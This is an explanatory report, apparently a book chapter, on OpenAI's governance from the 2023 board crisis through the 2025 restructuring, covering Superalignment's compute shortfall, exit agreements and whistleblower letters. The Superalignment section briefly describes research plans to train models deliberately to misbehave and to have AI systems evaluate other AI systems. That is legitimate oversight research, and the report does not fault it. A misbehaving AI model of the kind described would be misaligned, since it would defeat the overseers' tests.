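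The example also shows a weakness in the financial explanation. The engineer gains if Altman returns, whether or not she signs. If her signature has one chance in a thousand of changing the outcome, it is worth about $1,600 to her. The sale therefore gave staff a strong reason to want Altman back but a much weaker reason to sign a threat. Carrying out the threat might also have cost them money. Microsoft's chief technology officer promised to match their compensation but did not say publicly whether that covered the units they already held.

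### Why nearly everyone signed

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* attributes the revolt partly to money and partly to a preference for the company OpenAI had become since ChatGPT's success. In this account, most staff wanted to work at a conventional startup with equity worth millions rather than at a cautious research lab. These motives fit the outcome, but so do several others.

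Loyalty to Altman was one reason staff signed. He had hired many of the signatories and led the company through its success, and staff filled social media with the slogan "OpenAI is nothing without its people". But signing did not necessarily mean trusting him. Sutskever had spent months documenting what he considered Altman's dishonesty, and Murati had complaints of her own, yet both signed. In testimony in 2026, Sutskever said he had feared that OpenAI would be destroyed. Murati gave a similar explanation, that the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). She also described rivals, including Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, trying to recruit her staff that weekend.

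The board made this fear worse by explaining so little. Staff had to weigh a single phrase about candour against the loss of their leaders and perhaps their employer. Murati and Nadella both pressed the directors for a fuller justification, but Nadella got no details. He later called the board's handling "amateur city". If the directors had given examples on Friday, some staff might have hesitated on Monday, though it is impossible to know how many.

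Pressure from colleagues probably accounts for the last few hundred names, since refusing to sign is more conspicuous when nine in ten colleagues have signed than when half have. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that some employees had felt pressed to sign and that hardly anyone wanted to work at Microsoft. In a May 2024 podcast interview, The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Toner said that people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. She also thought that staff had heard of only two possibilities, Altman's immediate return or the end of the company, and that some supported his return because of the coming share sale and others because they loved their work.

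Money best explains why the revolt started with such force, since long-serving employees had the most influence and held the most units. It doesn't explain why nearly all the staff signed; fear that the company would collapse and pressure from colleagues are more likely reasons. Nobody has published a survey of the signatories, so any estimate of how much each motive mattered is a judgement.

### Toner's case against Altman

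Toner's central claim is that the board could not do its job because it could not believe what Altman told it. Her examples, which Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* summarises, were these:

- He did not tell the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner learned of it on Twitter.
- He did not tell it that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.
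- He gave it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.
- He lied to other directors in an attempt to push Toner off the board. She had co-written a research paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's.

In October 2023 two executives also told the directors that they could not trust Altman and described his behaviour as "psychological abuse", according to Zeff's (2024) account of the podcast, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'*. Toner said that Altman could explain any single incident, but that the incidents together left the board unable to rely on him. The directors told almost nobody before they removed him because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them if he found out.

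She repeated the core of this account in *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, from the Swiss broadcaster SRF, saying that the board lacked the information it needed to make sure the company did the right thing, and could not do so without trusting the chief executive. A different explanation circulated in the first days. Fortune (2023) reported anonymous claims that Sutskever and Altman had clashed over how fast to sell AI products. Shear, who had asked the directors for their reasons before taking the job, wrote at the time that they had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

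### The law firm's review and OpenAI's reply

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry out the promised investigation. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved hastily, without warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to answer, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company. OpenAI announced on the same day that Altman would rejoin the board and that three new directors would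 join it.

Taylor and Summers relied on the review when they rejected Toner and McCauley's claims in *The Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. They also pointed out that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for months. This makes it easier to understand why OpenAI didn't tell the board about the release, but it doesn't contradict Toner's statement that nobody told her.

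The review supports Toner's account more than OpenAI's use of it suggests. Both describe a loss of trust, and a board may dismiss a chief executive it doesn't trust without proving that his conduct required it. But the conclusion that safety played no part is hard to separate from the question of trust. Directors who suspect that a chief executive misinforms them about safety processes may be unable to supervise safety, even if they don't object to any particular product. Without the full findings, outsiders cannot tell how the lawyers dealt with this.

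### What witnesses said under oath

Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company over its turn toward profit. At the trial in spring 2026, several people involved in the dismissal gave sworn testimony to a jury.

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati. At the board's request, he compiled a 52-page document of evidence for what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*. He also confirmed that after the dismissal the remaining directors met Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion in 2026. It was presumably worth far less in 2023, but he already had a great deal to lose when he voted against Altman, so money cannot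 have decided that first vote.

Murati supplied the most specific evidence on safety. She testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). This supports Toner's complaint about safety processes, though Altman made the statement to Murati, not to the board of directors. Murati also criticized how the directors dismissed him, which she said "caused complete and utter chaos" (Financial Express, *‘My concern with Sam was…’*). Shivon Zilis, a former director, backed Toner on another point, saying the board had voiced extreme concern that OpenAI released ChatGPT without informing it.

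Altman called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal". When Musk's lawyer questioned him about the accusations of dishonesty, he mostly asked for the specific testimony or said he was not aware of them, according to Gold and Delouya (2026) in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*. In their testimony, Microsoft's Nadella denied ever demanding Altman's reinstatement, while McCauley recalled that Nadella had wanted to restore things as they were.

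Many of these witnesses had interests of their own. Sutskever and Murati now run competing AI companies, and Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him. But Sutskever's stake in OpenAI gave him a reason to protect its reputation, and Murati said she had wanted Altman to stay, which makes their criticism of him more credible. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's charitable obligations, so the verdict did not decide whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

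### Staff power against the safety board

OpenAI's staff forced out most of the board without a union or a vote. Hirschman's account of exit and voice explains much of their strength. Employees who leave one at a time lose their colleagues and their projects, but Microsoft had offered to hire everyone at once, with the same leaders and plenty of computing power. That made the threat to leave far more credible than any Google's petitioners could make. The board had upset the status quo only three days earlier, so staff were also defending it, which is easier than changing it, according to Belfield.

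The board had the legal authority to choose the chief executive, but it did not control the staff's skill or Microsoft's computers, and the company depended on both. Toner said that opponents tried to use this weakness, and that a company lawyer told the directors they would breach their duties if they did not resign and OpenAI fell apart. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that she regarded this as an intimidation tactic. Toner answered that the directors owed their duty to the mission first. According to the staff letter, the board went further and said that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission.

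That position makes sense for a nonprofit that fears dangerous AI, because humanity may be better off without a reckless lab. But Microsoft's offer greatly weakened the argument. Destroying OpenAI would not have stopped the research, because the staff could have continued similar work inside one of the world's largest companies, with no nonprofit above them.

The safety specialists did not save the board either. Jan Leike, who led the team working on the control of future superhuman AI together with Sutskever, publicly called on the directors to resign. He could do so without opposing safety, because the signatories thought that the board had endangered the mission, and a safety team can do little at a company that no longer exists. Six months later Leike resigned, complaining that safety had lost out to products.

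Altman's return matters more for the board's authority than the staff's motives do. OpenAI's directors kept the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, but any future directors who wanted to use it had to expect that employees and the main investor could reverse the decision within a week. Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. At OpenAI, much of that pressure came through the employees, whose pay depended on the company's value. The board had also told them almost nothing about why it had dismissed Altman.

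## OpenAI's safety teams and exit agreements, 2024 to 2026

When OpenAI's staff brought Sam Altman back in November 2023, the company had a four-month-old team called Superalignment that studied how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Six months later, the team's two leaders resigned and OpenAI closed it. The resignations also drew attention to OpenAI's contracts for departing staff, under which former employees who criticized the company could lose equity they had already earned.

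### What OpenAI promised Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend. The usual method at the time relied on people to rate a model's answers, which stops working once the answers are too complex for people to judge. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Leike and Sutskever proposed to solve this problem within four years by building an automated researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and running it on a vast scale. They planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and to search for harmful behaviour and its causes inside the models. They also planned to deliberately train some models to misbehave, to check whether their tests detected it.

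OpenAI promised its alignment initiative "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute means computing power, mostly the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Leike wrote at the time that the 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The promise had no schedule. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team, who said nobody had explained whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or a little at first and most of it at the end. The 20 per cent was also a share of only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the company kept buying more. Suppose that OpenAI's chips could do 100 units of work a year in July 2023, and that its capacity then doubled annually.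 The team's share of all OpenAI's computing power would have been as follows.

| Year | OpenAI's capacity | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 2 units for three years, then 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The doubling is an assumption, but any fast growth has the same effect. A promise that sounded like a fifth of the company's resources could have amounted to about 1 per cent of them by the third year.

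### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never received close to 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

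Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortage of computing power got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, never came back to work, and he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments about its budget. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start, which would mean the fight did not cause the shortage.

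The team still produced some research. In December 2023 it published an experiment in which a weak model supervised a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman AI. The researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2. On language tasks GPT-4 did considerably better than the weaker model, though not as well as when it was trained on correct answers. More ambitious projects stalled for lack of chips, according to one of Kahn's sources.

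Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike had made the same complaint under his own name a few days earlier, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Whether OpenAI broke its promise is harder to establish. It clearly did if it owed the team 20 per cent every year, but if it could leave most of the computing power until the fourth year, it had not yet broken the promise when it closed the team after ten months. OpenAI had also dedicated the computing power to superintelligence alignment, with Superalignment as its main bet, but it expected other teams to contribute, so managers could argue that those teams' work counted.

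In August 2024 Altman described the commitment as allocating at least 20 per cent of computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This promise is much looser because it could include routine product testing that OpenAI had to do anyway. OpenAI has not published figures that would let outsiders check either version.

### Leike's resignation and the company's reply

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024 and spoke warmly of the company. Leike resigned the same week, then explained why in a series of public posts. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He wanted the company to put far more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including security, monitoring and alignment. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled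 for computing power, while safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by appealing to his former colleagues to change the culture.

OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of the Superalignment team that it was closing the team and moving them to other teams. Altman and Brockman answered Leike in a joint post, thanking him and agreeing that OpenAI had to "keep elevating" its safety work as models improved. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, they also said that they weren't sure when future models would meet the company's safety bar and that it was fine if this delayed releases. They emphasized rigorous tests of the models then in development more than theories about how to control much more capable ones. They did not address the missing computing power.

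This was partly a real disagreement about research. Altman and Brockman believed that people learn how to make AI safe by building and releasing it and watching what happens. Leike thought that some of the work had to be finished before dangerous systems existed. But the company had accepted his view ten months earlier, when it announced that current methods would not work on superintelligence, and it had not since claimed to have solved the problem.

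Salib saw the closure as proof that OpenAI had abandoned safety. He considered whether the team had become obsolete and its leaders were trying to stay relevant, but rejected this because Sutskever and Leike could easily have moved to well-paid work on more capable models. He also argued that OpenAI was the best place in the world for safety research, so researchers who cared about it would leave only if the company had given up on it. This second argument is weaker, because Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to lead similar work and so did not have to give up his research to leave.

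### How many safety researchers left

The most widely repeated figure comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and about 16 remained by August. He described the departures as people "individually giving up", not as a coordinated protest.

The count is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on whom he regarded as working on AGI safety. OpenAI's response to Goldman neither confirmed nor corrected it. Kokotajlo suspected that most of those who left shared his fear that OpenAI was close to AGI and unprepared for it, but said he could not speak for all of them. But John Schulman, a co-founder on his list, wrote that he was leaving for Anthropic because he wanted to return to hands-on technical work, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to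 alignment research.

Kokotajlo also said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish about AGI risk, which discouraged those who stayed from trying to publish. Timnit Gebru had faced a similar obstacle at Google four years earlier. Kokotajlo thought that incentives and majority opinion shaped which views seemed reasonable inside the company, so he was not surprised that employees concluded it would be good for humanity if OpenAI won the race. His only regret was that he had not left before the board crisis.

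### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

In October 2024, OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, which advised the company on whether it and the rest of the world could cope with more powerful AI. According to Piedmont Exedra, Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, testified at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit that the team worried in particular about a small number of companies gaining disproportionate power.

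OpenAI closed the team when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He wanted to publish more freely and to be less biased than an employee can be. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry, but gave no separate reason for breaking up the team. The team's economists moved under a new chief economist, and the other members joined various teams. Campbell left at the end of the year, after two safety teams had closed, according to Courthouse News.

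OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under the researcher Joshua Achiam and closed it in February 2026. Altman had said that Achiam would work across the company to get its culture and everything else right for the mission. When TechCrunch reported the closure, OpenAI described the team as a support function that helped employees and the public understand the mission, and attributed the change to routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. Six or seven people moved to other teams, and Achiam became chief futurist.

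Superalignment ran experiments on models, AGI Readiness gave policy advice, and Mission Alignment mostly explained the company's purpose. Mission Alignment's closure is therefore weak evidence of how much technical safety research OpenAI was doing in 2026, and the company still employed safety researchers, including the three it dismissed that October. But none of the three teams lasted much longer than 17 months under its name, although OpenAI had planned four years for Superalignment's work.

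### The case for and against a specialist team

There is a respectable argument for closing a team like Superalignment. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, raised the possibility that safety researchers do more good working alongside other researchers than apart from them. A method for controlling models is useful only if the people who train them adopt it, and they may be more likely to adopt it from a colleague than from a separate department. Spreading safety researchers across teams also makes it harder for other engineers to leave safety to them.

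Research that takes years and has no immediate product needs protection from people with urgent deadlines. Specialists who work together can check one another's results, plan experiments that none of them could run alone, and have a leader speak for them. Leike's complaint attracted attention because he had run the team and knew what it had asked for and been refused. A safety researcher placed among product engineers would have found it harder to notice the pattern of refusals, let alone describe it publicly.

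Platformer compared OpenAI with Meta, Google and Twitter, where idealistic specialists also had support until commercial pressure grew. After some of them spoke out, their company dissolved the team and announced that safety was now everyone's responsibility. That announcement would be more convincing if the company also changed what other employees had to do. OpenAI could close its Superalignment team without changing any product team's deadlines, because no release required Superalignment's approval.

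The team's main weakness was therefore its dependence on managers who could refuse it computing power every quarter. A separate team with a guaranteed budget might have worked, and so might a dispersed one whose members could delay a release, but OpenAI's researchers had neither a guaranteed budget nor the power to delay releases. Dispersal also made the original promise of 20 per cent harder to check, because there was no longer a single team whose budget could be compared with it.

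### How the exit agreements worked

Leike's criticism was unusual because former OpenAI employees rarely criticised the company in public. On 17 May 2024, the day he posted it, the journalist Kelsey Piper explained one reason in Vox. OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement with three connected parts:

- **Non-disparagement.** They could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives.
- **Secrecy.** They could not even acknowledge that this clause existed.
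- **Loss of equity.** They could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign, or if they signed and later broke the agreement.

Vested equity is the shares, or in OpenAI's case profit participation units, that an employee has already earned by working for a set time. Companies commonly cancel unvested equity when an employee leaves, but taking back vested equity is more like reclaiming last year's salary. Business Insider cited a California employment lawyer's view that the threat to do so was "egregious and unusual".

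According to documents that Vox published on 22 May, departing staff had 60 days to sign a release of claims or lose their units. In two cases the offer expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. The company's documents also gave it broad power to exclude former employees from share sales, the only way to cash in units. Exclusion could make the units almost worthless even if the company never formally cancelled them.

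The secrecy clause made the other two more effective. Job applicants could not learn about the terms from people who had left, and colleagues could not easily compare what they had signed. Outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee was content or was worried but bound by the agreement.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, which put at risk equity worth about $1.7 million. He estimated that this was 85 per cent of his family's net worth, so losing it would have left them with about $300,000. In April he had no way of knowing that OpenAI would back down in May. He still had an ordinary duty to protect confidential information, but because he had not signed, he was free to reveal that OpenAI had asked him to give up his right to criticise it.

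### What Altman knew and what OpenAI withdrew

The day after Piper's first report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before.

Vox's documents made these statements harder to believe. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the threat. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that managed OpenAI's equity. Those papers included the broad powers over former employees' units. Chief executives sometimes sign papers they have not read closely, so his signature does not prove that he knew how managers used those powers.

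In an April 2025 court declaration, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of these practices, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had by then joined Anthropic, a competitor. Without the internal messages between Altman and the managers who handled departures, it remains unclear how much Altman knew.

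On 23 May OpenAI wrote to current and former staff that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It apologised for not changing the language sooner, according to NBC Los Angeles. Quartz reports that the company also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual. In a mutual clause the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Employees usually negotiate such terms individually, so the exception probably applied mostly to senior people, who tend to know the most. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

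OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel departing employees' vested equity within a week of Piper's first report, but it never restored Superalignment's computing budget. Dropping the threat was a small concession if the company had indeed never carried it out, whereas computing power was expensive and scarce. The exit terms also affected the pay of every employee with equity, including the many who had no strong opinion about superintelligence, so safety staff could count on much broader support when they objected to those terms.

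### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Superalignment, lost his job in April 2024, before the exit terms became public. In a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written a memo the previous year warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its models or its most important research secrets. By his account, he shared the memo with colleagues and some of the leadership, then sent it to members of the board after a serious security incident a few weeks later. He said human resources gave him a formal warning for sending it to the board.

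OpenAI said it dismissed Aschenbrenner over a leak. By his account, the leak was a document of ideas about preparing for AGI that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He said that colleagues often shared documents this way and that he had removed anything sensitive. The company considered a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 confidential. He also said managers told him that they were dismissing him, rather than giving him another warning, because of the security memo.

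An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

Aschenbrenner admits sending a document outside the company, and OpenAI does not deny that he took his concerns to the board. They disagree about what part his memo to the board played in his dismissal, and neither has published the dismissal papers. The alleged warning over the memo matters more for other staff than the leak does, because a board can't oversee a chief executive well if employees risk punishment for telling directors about a security problem.

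### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo was one of the organisers. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only current employee of any lab to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing to warn about at his own employer.

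The signatories argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will set up an anonymous way for current and former employees to raise such concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation.
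3. It will support open criticism and let current and former employees raise these concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI had just conceded most of the letter's first principle. The fourth was the most controversial. Achiam, who would later lead Mission Alignment, publicly agreed that some whistleblower protection made sense but thought the letter was a serious mistake. He argued that AI lab employees have very different ideas of what counts as dangerous. He also argued that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they thought those researchers might publish what they heard, which would leave safety staff with less information and less influence.

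The letter had some safeguards against this. Its signatories accepted that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous channel existed, should use it first. Until then, employees would remain free to go public. OpenAI had opened an anonymous hotline for staff, but a company hotline lacks the independent recipients that the letter's second principle required. That freedom would therefore have applied almost everywhere at the time, with each employee deciding alone whether a risk was serious enough to disclose. Achiam's objection is strong against this temporary arrangement but much weaker against the proposed permanent system, in which employees would first take their concerns to people who could judge them confidentially.

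Platformer objected that the signatories offered few details. Their confidentiality agreements partly explain why. Kokotajlo made one specific complaint in the New York Times, saying some OpenAI staff believed Microsoft had tested a new version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper safety review. Microsoft denied this but later withdrew the denial, according to the newspaper. OpenAI replied to the signatories that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" was crucial. No frontier lab publicly adopted all four of the signatories' principles in response.

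### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board responded to the departures by creating the Safety and Security Committee in late May 2024. The committee was to make recommendations to the full board about safety and security decisions, and it had 90 days to review the company's processes and safeguards. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, presented it as a replacement for Superalignment, although Superalignment's job had been research.

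Altman led the committee with three other directors, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Bret Taylor, who chaired the board. Several of OpenAI's technical managers also joined. The arrangement was flawed because it put Altman, the chief executive, in charge of reviewing the leadership priorities that Leike had complained about.

Altman left the committee in September 2024, when its review ended. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security and had joined the board in August, became its chairman. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and the fourth member was Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency. OpenAI said that managers would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. No safety team at the company had held that power. OpenAI's restructuring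 in October 2025 changed the committee's position again.

The new committee had no seat for staff and, like the full board, relied mostly on managers for its information. But it was independent of the chief executive, whom Superalignment had depended on for its budget. Outsiders can't easily judge how the committee has used its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

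## Former OpenAI staff against the company's restructuring, 2024 to 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the business. The company's Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit's board. Under the plan, the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit and the interests of people it affects alongside those of shareholders. It would "run and control" OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit would hold shares in it and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. Former employees were among the plan's most prominent opponents. In May 2025, OpenAI gave up trying to end the nonprofit's control but kept most of what its investors wanted.

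### Why OpenAI wanted ordinary shares

Altman's dismissal in 2023 showed investors how much power the nonprofit's board had over the company they were funding. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the restructuring effort to his removal and return.

OpenAI's fullest public defence is its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. They wrote that GPT-3, released in 2020, took over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier, far more than donations could buy. By 2025 Elon Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in a year and Google $75 billion. These rivals could offer investors and recruits ordinary shares, while OpenAI could offer only capped profit interests, which were harder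 to understand. The lawyers argued that if OpenAI fell behind, AGI might end up with a few companies that had no charitable mission.

Some of OpenAI's funding already depended on the change. According to the lawyers, many potential investors declined because of the structure, and those who did invest made their money conditional on "near-term structure changes". Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter against the plan, quotes an OpenAI court filing under which some investors could escape part of their funding commitments, and others could take their money back with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure.

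Investors in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of October 2024 reportedly gained a right to reclaim their money if the conversion took longer than two years. NBC San Diego reports that the next round, in March 2025, was worth $40 billion and valued OpenAI at $300 billion. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led it, disclosed that the sum could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

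The letter's signatories replied that investors had complained about OpenAI's complicated capital structure, and that the company had not explained why simplifying it required ending nonprofit control. The signatories were largely right, because the investors later accepted a structure in which the nonprofit kept formal control. The signatories also disputed the claim that humanity would be better off if OpenAI won the race. In their view, the best reason to prefer OpenAI was its duty to put humanity first, which the plan would have removed.

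### What managers had told staff

On 11 April 2025 the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig asked the federal court in *Musk v. OpenAI* to accept an amicus brief from twelve former OpenAI employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, Rosie Campbell and Todor Markov. Most of the twelve had worked on safety or policy, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025). Musk argued that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and the twelve could describe what its managers had told staff about that purpose.

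The twelve former employees wrote that managers had called nonprofit control "critical" to the mission and had used it to recruit people, according to Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025). Altman had stressed it at an all-staff meeting in late 2020. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that some recruits had turned down rival companies because of nonprofit control. The twelve also argued that without it, OpenAI would have more reason to race its competitors and cut corners on safety.

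A statement OpenAI made in 2019 supports part of this account. When it set up the capped-profit company, it said that all investors and employees signed agreements putting its charter first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake as a result.

OpenAI responded that its nonprofit would remain. It added that Anthropic, where some of the twelve now worked, was also a public benefit corporation. Their employment at a competitor is a reason to read their brief carefully, but it does not change what managers said in 2020.

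In early May the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to accept the brief. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues she had to decide. OpenAI was the only party to make formal use of it. Two weeks later, its lawyers quoted the brief to Bonta as evidence that the 2019 structure had protected the mission well.

### The letter to the attorneys general

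The open letter appeared on 23 April, and its signatories also sent it to the nonprofit's board, according to Fortune. Page Hedley, a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, helped to organise it. "Ultimately, I'm worried about who owns and controls this technology once it's created," he told the Associated Press, in a story carried by MarketBeat. He was one of ten former employees who signed. Five of the ten had also joined the brief, so 17 former employees opposed the plan in at least one of the two documents. Other signatories included three Nobel laureates (the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz) and Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired from its Ethical AI team.

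The letter went to Bonta and to Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, so state attorneys general act for the people it is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Under the December plan, the attorneys general would have kept their authority over the nonprofit but lost it over the business. Only shareholders could have sued the business's directors for striking the wrong balance between profit and mission.

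The signatories asked the two officials to demand an explanation from OpenAI and to stop the transfer of control. They argued that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because money could not buy it the same influence over AGI. They compared the transfer to a nuclear safety charity selling the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

A coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had already petitioned Bonta on 9 April. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025) asked him to halt the restructuring and have OpenAI's charitable assets moved to independent nonprofits. The petitioners mainly wanted to preserve the charity's wealth for the public, while the former employees wanted the charity to keep control of the lab.

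### Why the opponents had already left

No current OpenAI employee was named on the brief or the open letter, although in 2023 nearly all the staff had signed a letter to the board within a day. Staff now had a financial reason to accept the plan, which would give them ordinary shares and bring in money that supported the share price. Objecting publicly would also have helped Musk, who was suing OpenAI.

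Former employees had less to fear because OpenAI had released most of them from their non-disparagement clauses in May 2024. But at least one, Markov, had savings in OpenAI equity, according to Goldman, so he stood to lose money if his side won and the company's value fell.

Hirschman's point that those who care most tend to leave first also applies to OpenAI. Many of the people most committed to nonprofit control had resigned by 2025, several of them over safety. Nobody has published a survey of those who stayed, so their silence could mean agreement, caution or indifference.

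Because the opponents had already left OpenAI, they could not threaten to quit, as employees had in 2023. But they knew what managers had promised, and they took that knowledge to officials with power over the company.

### The reversal and the new ownership

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later its lawyers told California Attorney General Rob Bonta it was "just not true" that the company proposed to eliminate that control. The denial was accurate for the new plan but not for the one the petitioners had opposed in April.

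On 28 October, OpenAI completed what it called its recapitalisation, the exchange of old profit interests for shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake, worth about $130 billion, in the new company. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and current and former staff and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that he would not oppose the plan in court.

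The foundation's stake is much larger than its earlier equity, which was reportedly about 2 per cent, but the foundation gave up its right to all profits above the investors' caps.

| Total profits eventually paid out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
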